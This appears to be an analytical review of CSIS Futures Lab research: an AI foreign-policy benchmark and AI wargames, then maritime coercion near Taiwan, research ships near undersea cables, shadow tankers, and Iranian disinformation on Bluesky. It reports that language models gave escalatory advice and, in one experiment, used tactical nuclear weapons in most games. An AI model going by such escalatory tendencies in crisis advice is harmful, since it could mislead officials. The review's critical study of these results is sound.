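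The results show that two models can give quite different advice on the same crisis. An official who picks a model because it writes well may unknowingly pick one that gives more warlike advice.

Those models are now obsolete. Jensen and colleagues withheld most of the questions so that they could rerun the test on newer models without the answers leaking into training data. In April 2025 CSIS's *Hawkish AI?* added the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, which was among the more forceful. The conference version, *Critical Foreign Policy Decision (CFPD) Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), appeared in May 2026 with only those eight models. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to what a current model would recommend. ChinaTalk's *$25k Contest* invited new tests of models in foreign policy crises and cited the CSIS benchmark as a forerunner.

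Scale AI has an interest in the conclusions. The company funds the Futures Lab, supplies it with the Donovan platform, and employed four of the benchmark's seven authors. The lab recommended that governments test models more and tailor them to their needs, and Scale AI advertises its help with both. The proposal for the NSC also said that vendors with experience of classified networks and tailored models could build the system at once, although it named no company. The advice to buy more testing and tuning therefore deserves more scrutiny than the benchmark's scores. These ties don't make the measurements wrong. Meta also funds the lab, and its Llama 8B came out among the most forceful models, a result a sponsor is unlikely to have wanted.

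### Tuning on past decisions

The benchmark strengthens one part of Jensen and Macias's earlier case, because if untuned models have tendencies that nobody in government chose, the NSC has a reason to adapt one before using it. Jensen told NPR that when researchers asked a model about deterrence in the Arctic, it took "deterrence" to mean policing and speculated about arresting Indigenous people for throwing snowballs. He thought training on treaties and diplomatic cables would teach models the language of foreign policy.

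Besides vocabulary, a model trained on past decisions learns which options officials usually chose and which they never considered. If Biden's NSC was too cautious, as the Ukraine example implies, a model tuned on its papers would tend to treat that caution as normal, even when helping a new team that wanted to be less cautious. Jensen and colleagues warned of a similar danger in ordinary training data, which might give models a picture of the world that is outdated or skewed towards certain periods.

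Tuning a model towards the new president's views would cause the opposite problem. *Hawkish AI?* advised agencies to align models with political goals, which it acknowledged might change. A model tuned to the president's goals is poorly suited to testing whether they are mistaken, and Jensen and Macias had promised recommendations based on data instead of assumptions. Asking the model only for summaries and questions would reduce the risk but not remove it, because the model could still leave out a dissenting memo or an awkward question.

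The final step of the proposal, AI-generated scenarios for tabletop exercises, has more support. In *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, Panda and Reddie (2026) endorsed using models to write scenarios, help players anticipate an opponent and analyse notes afterwards. They objected to games in which models play every side, such as Kenneth Payne's experiment, where models used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of games. They called it a "category error" to treat these as wargames, because wargames are for studying human judgement and a game without humans yields data only about models. League and Dawson replied in September 2026 that the definition should cover any decision-maker, since people and AI will increasingly decide together. They agreed that model-only games reveal much more about models than about people. In their small trials, models avoided nuclear war until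 the designers gave one side the explicit goal of settling a dispute on its terms. The two sides' agreement about what these games reveal matters more than their dispute over the definition, because an NSC would need to study a model's behaviour before relying on it.

Panda and Reddie's explanation for the escalation gives some support to using the archive. Governments exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons in public because threats have to be credible, while records of the private meetings where officials doubt those threats rarely reach a model's training data. NSC records would supply some of those doubts. But League and Dawson found that France always invaded Russia in 1812 in their Napoleonic games, whatever had happened earlier. A model that relies on old NSC papers might repeat history in a similar way.

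The NSC could check for this with fairly little effort by running the same scenarios before and after tuning, and by asking officials who attended a meeting whether the model's summary matched what they remembered. Jensen and Macias didn't include such a test in the proposal, and it should come before the playbooks.

### Macias's part in the lab's AI work

The benchmark paper by Jensen and colleagues cites Macias's work on the crisis game. It uses the 2024 report, "Algorithmic Stability", as evidence that AI doesn't necessarily lead to escalation in a wargame. It also mistakenly groups the report with attempts to evaluate language models through simulated crises, although all the game's players were human.

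He also contributed to *Channeling Augustus* (September 2025), a commentary in which Yayboke argued that the United States should use AI agents to decide whom its information operations abroad should target and when. Yayboke thanks Macias at the end for "his valuable contributions" but doesn't say what they were.

Macias is the listed contact for CSIS's *AI and the Future of Conflict*, a project covering military AI, the testing of models and AI for mediators. He is also the contact for the whole Futures Lab. The project listing suggests he has some role in running or representing the project, but it doesn't show that he wrote its research. The ten items on the project's page, dated July 2025 to January 2026, are all credited to other people.

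Macias's documented collaboration with Atalan on AI is the crisis game. The lab's listings show no AI collaboration between Macias and Reynolds, and CSIS's *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions Benchmark* lists nothing by Macias up to December 2025.

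## Research on maritime and information conflict, 2025 to 2026

Macias mainly studied ships, sanctions and propaganda, while his colleagues wrote most of the Futures Lab's work on language models. CSIS lists four podcast episodes and six written pieces by him from January to October 2026. Four of the written pieces are about shipping and two are about information warfare. AI isn't the main subject of any of the six, although he used a language model to help sort posts for one report.

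Much of this work is about gray-zone activity, in which a state pressures a rival without starting open armed conflict. To study it at sea, the lab relies on the automatic identification system (AIS), which broadcasts a ship's identity, position and course by radio. Receivers on land and in orbit pick up the signals, so a small team can follow thousands of ships. But crews can switch off the transmitter or enter false details, and a ship's track doesn't show why it took that route.

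### Chinese pressure on Taiwan

Thousands of civilian vessels pass near Taiwan, and a few may be there to intimidate it or cut its cables. CSIS's *Signals in the Swarm* (2025) describes how the lab tried to identify them. The lab found where ships gathered by making density maps, which shade each patch of sea by the number of position reports from it. It combined location with behaviour, timing and signs that a crew had altered the ship's identifying details. This narrowed about 12,000 vessels to 315, of which the lab flagged 128. Some of those may have had no connection to Beijing, because fishing crews also hide their positions to protect a good fishing ground or to fish illegally.

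In *The Geometry of Coercion* (May 2026), Macias and Jensen moved from studying suspicious boats to measuring the total pressure on Taiwan. They used open-source data on ships and aircraft from January 2020 to December 2025. They drew three rings in the waters around the island and measured how often Chinese vessels entered them and how close the vessels came. They focused particularly on the median line, an unofficial boundary down the middle of the Taiwan Strait, and the edge of Taiwan's contiguous zone, 24 nautical miles out. They also created a daily score called the Integrated Pressure Index.

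The average number of different China Coast Guard vessels entering Taiwan's near waters each day rose by more than 500 percent. Daily incursions into the second ring more than quadrupled. Chinese air force planes also made more visits to shared civilian and military airfields that may support missions near Taiwan. Macias and Jensen concluded that Beijing was trying to make coercion routine and wear down Taiwan's military readiness.

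The strain on Taiwan depends on how many ships there were to begin with, since a sixfold rise could mean going from half a ship a day to three, or from five to thirty. Better satellite coverage, or the coast guard choosing to broadcast its position more often, could account for some of the rise, though neither seems likely to explain all of it.

The bigger limitation is that the researchers had to infer the purpose of each movement. The Institute for the Study of War's *The PRC Normalizes Law Enforcement East of Taiwan* describes continuous coast guard patrols in 2026, after the CSIS data end. The institute's analysts thought the patrols resembled China's conduct in territorial disputes with other countries more than its usual coercion of Taiwan. An index that treats every coast guard ship in a ring as pressure on Taiwan will count such patrols too.

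Combining ships and planes adds to the difficulty, because a coast guard ship near the contiguous zone is a fairly direct challenge, while an air force plane at a shared airport may be there for training or repairs. Gapany objected in *Moving Beyond the Grey Zone* that "grey zone" has become a catch-all label, which makes it harder to tell kinds of pressure apart and choose a response.

Macias and Jensen recommended constant monitoring, help with Taiwan's readiness, and responses that the United States and its allies would authorise in advance. Advance authorisation would let these governments react quickly but leave them less time to assess whether a week of heavy activity near Taiwan was related to the island.

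### Research ships and undersea cables

In *China's Weaponization of Dual-Use Research Vessels for Undersea Data Dominance* (2026), Macias, Chang, Jensen and Nico Vacca, a research intern at the lab, asked whether Chinese research ships were gathering military intelligence near undersea cables. By their estimate, these cables carry 99 percent of international data, and repairs can take months.

The team followed more than 200 research vessels from 1 January 2020 to 9 December 2025, comparing China's with those of 47 other countries. The AIS data and map layers came from Optix, a platform made by General Atomics, one of the lab's funders. The team used its own classification framework to label persistent, ambiguous activity near cables and other undersea infrastructure, then tested whether Chinese ships behaved differently.

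Chinese ships spent a significantly larger share of their time near such infrastructure on the high seas, the waters outside any country's exclusive economic zone, which extends up to 200 nautical miles from the coast. Their activity near infrastructure also rose sharply in 2024, which the team hadn't expected.

The researchers added that Chinese vessels were in the top fifth for this activity in four of the last five years, although the dates they gave cover almost six years. If this only means that some Chinese ships reached the top fifth, it is weak evidence. If 20 Chinese ships were ranked at random, for example, the chance that at least one would be in the top fifth would be 1 − 0.8²⁰, or about 99 percent.

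The data would likely help China's navy. Some of the ships carry sonar that maps the seabed, and some missions release underwater gliders that collect data over a wide area. Measurements of temperature, salinity and currents help a navy tune its own sonar. Under China's policy of "military-civil fusion", civilian research also serves the armed forces. But Macias and colleagues also wrote that China "would undoubtedly seek to sabotage" this infrastructure in a future conflict, and ship tracks aren't enough evidence for that certainty.

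The same tracks have innocent explanations. The team pointed to ships sailing back and forth in parallel "lawnmower" lines, but anyone mapping the seabed does that, including a geologist. Mining is another reason to be far out at sea. Alberts and Fox, in *Are China’s Deep-Sea Mining Vessels Surveilling US Submarines?*, described a Chinese research ship's voyage in June 2025 to a part of the Pacific rich in polymetallic nodules, rocks that contain nickel and cobalt. (They also asked whether mining was its only purpose.)

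Geography could also explain part of the difference between countries, though not the jump in 2024. The United States and Russia have much larger exclusive economic zones than China, so their scientists can do more work without reaching the high seas. A better test would compare Chinese ships with others working in the same stretch of ocean.

When asked about an earlier CSIS study of 64 Chinese survey vessels, an American expert said in The Cipher Brief's *China's Effort to Map the Seabed* that the United States does similar work. If the US Navy uses its own ships for this work, a comparison of civilian research fleets would miss much of the American activity.

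Macias and colleagues illustrated the pattern with two ships, the *Xiang Yang Hong 06* and the *Ke Xue*. They also described what they considered a likely intelligence mission against Russia, China's partner, in the summer of 2024. *China's Summer of 2024*, from the US Naval War College's China Maritime Studies Institute, is more cautious about the *Ke Xue*'s voyage in the Bering Sea that summer. The institute's researchers judged that the voyage's main purpose was unknown, but that the Chinese military would get the data anyway. They also found that another Chinese research ship had worked inside Russia's exclusive economic zone and visited Russia that summer, which looks more like cooperation than spying.

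The CSIS team wanted governments to publish evidence of suspicious activity through an international forum, run joint law-enforcement patrols near cables, and pay for regional repair hubs and shared repair ships. The repair proposal is the strongest because it would help after an accident or an attack, without anyone having to determine which it was. Patrols could watch a foreign research ship on the high seas but would usually have no right to stop it. Article 87 of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea lists scientific research among the freedoms of the high seas, as The East is Read's *The Xue Long 2 Incident* notes in setting out the Chinese case.

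Tom's Hardware covered the findings in October 2026 in *Chinese research vessels loiter near Pacific undersea cables*. Sky News, BFM Business and *CommonWealth Magazine* had cited Macias on related subjects in the months before.

### Sanctions and the shadow fleet

Macias also wrote three shorter pieces on the shadow fleet, the tankers that hide their ownership, identity or position to carry sanctioned oil. In December 2025, CSIS published *Ghost Busters*, his commentary with Jensen on options for breaking Russia's fleet. *What the Bella-1 Teaches Us About Targeting Shadow Fleets*, which he wrote alone, followed in January 2026. In September he, Tobias Oestreich and Jensen covered the Arctic in *The Melting Arctic Lifeline for Russia's Shadow Fleet*.

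Vakhrusheva (2025), in *Russia Risks Arctic Environmental Disaster in Pursuit of Profit and Power*, reported 13 shadow tankers on the Northern Sea Route along Russia's Arctic coast in 2024, seven carrying oil and six carrying liquefied natural gas. In 2025, a hundred ships under international sanctions used the route, nearly a third of its cargo ships. The increase is probably real, but the two counts use different definitions, and the 2025 count can rise just because a government adds ships to its sanctions list.

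Shadow tankers are also hard to study with the lab's usual data. Vakhrusheva noted that their crews often switch off the transponders, so a map of AIS positions will tend to leave out the ships whose crews are trying hardest to avoid detection.

### Iranian narratives on Bluesky

For CSIS's *Tapping into America's Distaste for Forever Wars* (May 2026), Macias and Vacca measured how widely posts spread on the social network Bluesky during the US and Israeli war with Iran. In 2023, Macias and his co-authors had relied on examples for their claims about Russian propaganda. For the 2026 study, he and Vacca collected 9,012 posts from the feeds of 19 suspected Iranian disinformation accounts, covering 28 February to 31 March 2026. About 58 percent were the accounts' own posts, and the rest were reposts from other people.

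The program BERTopic turned each post into numbers that represent its meaning and grouped posts with similar numbers. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a language model from Anthropic, then analysed the narratives in the posts. Macias and Vacca reviewed both sets of groupings, made ten clusters, and merged them into three themes.

They also used regression to estimate how each theme affected reposts, controlling for other features of a post, such as its sentiment.

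| Theme | Average reposts | Average likes | Regression estimate for reposts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iran as both victim and military success | 45 | 138 | About 35% fewer than baseline |
| Israel's war of choice | 54 | 142 | About 20% more |
| Divisions within the West | 150 | 470 | About 41% more |

Posts about Western divisions included complaints about fuel prices and claims that the war was a distraction from the Epstein files. They averaged almost three times as many reposts as posts about Israel. But in the regression, the difference was only about 18 percent (1.41 / 1.20 = 1.175). Other features of the posts, or a few that went viral, must explain most of the raw gap.

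Macias and Vacca also found that negative posts spread further but toxic ones spread less. A one-unit rise in positive sentiment was associated with 36.6 percent fewer reposts, and a one-unit rise in toxicity with 62.4 percent fewer. These figures aren't directly comparable, because the sentiment scale runs from −1 to 1 and the toxicity scale from 0 to 1. A rise across the full sentiment scale corresponds to about 60 percent fewer reposts (1 − 0.634²), almost the same as for toxicity.

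A more serious problem is that, unless the network data are very incomplete, at least two-thirds of the reposts counted under the divisive theme went to posts by other people that the suspected accounts had shared. The theme made up 23 percent of the dataset, or about 2,070 posts, which at 150 reposts each comes to roughly 311,000 reposts. In the network analysis, the most-reposted suspected account received 5,489 reposts. Even if all 19 suspected accounts had received that many, their total would be about 104,000.

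This could produce the main result even if no Iranian campaign had succeeded. People usually repost things that are already popular, so a viral complaint by an American politician could enter the dataset because a suspected account shared it. Its thousands of reposts would then count towards the success of an Iranian narrative.

The network results have a similar flaw. Macias and Vacca found 15 communities, most of them centred on a single suspected account, with few links between them. But they built the network from ordinary users' interactions with those 19 accounts and left out the users' ties to each other, so the communities were likely to form around the accounts anyway.

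They also read too much into a statistic called lift, which divides the share of a community that engages with an account by the share of all users who do. The highest lift was 68.8. Since at most 100 percent of a community can engage with an account, at most 1/68.8 of all users, or about 1.5 percent, engaged with this one. A very high lift therefore mostly indicates a small account, but CSIS interpreted it as unusually strong affinity.

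Nobody has shown that the 19 accounts were Iranian. The researchers picked them from Bluesky's Discover feed because they shared traits with accounts in earlier research, such as bot-like posting and links to Iranian websites that the US Justice Department had flagged. They called the sample "high-confidence" but declined to attribute it to Iran. Some of the people behind the accounts may simply have opposed the war, as 61 percent of Americans did in a poll the researchers cited. The earlier research had also described Iranian accounts as anti-Israel and anti-Trump, so it isn't surprising that accounts chosen to match it showed those themes.

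By comparison, Kornick reported for Fox News that Clemson University researchers had linked only five accounts on Bluesky to Iran's Revolutionary Guard, and 47 on X. Bluesky was also a small part of the information war. ISD's *How pro-Iran networks gained a billion views on war propaganda* (2026) found that two pro-Iranian networks on X drew more than a billion views in the war's first month. These figures don't measure how many people changed their minds.

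Macias and Vacca recommended labeling state-sponsored posts and running a bipartisan counter-messaging campaign with video, which spread better than text in their data. They also wanted platforms to use AI agents to find disinformation accounts, which human moderators would review before removal. Labels and removals both require knowing who runs an account, which the researchers couldn't establish for the 19 they studied closely. An AI agent looking for the same signs across a whole platform would probably flag many ordinary critics of the war, and a moderator with a few minutes per account would have trouble telling them apart from Iranian operatives. Macias, Vacca and Jensen also wrote a companion commentary, *How to Lose an Information War in 10 Days*.
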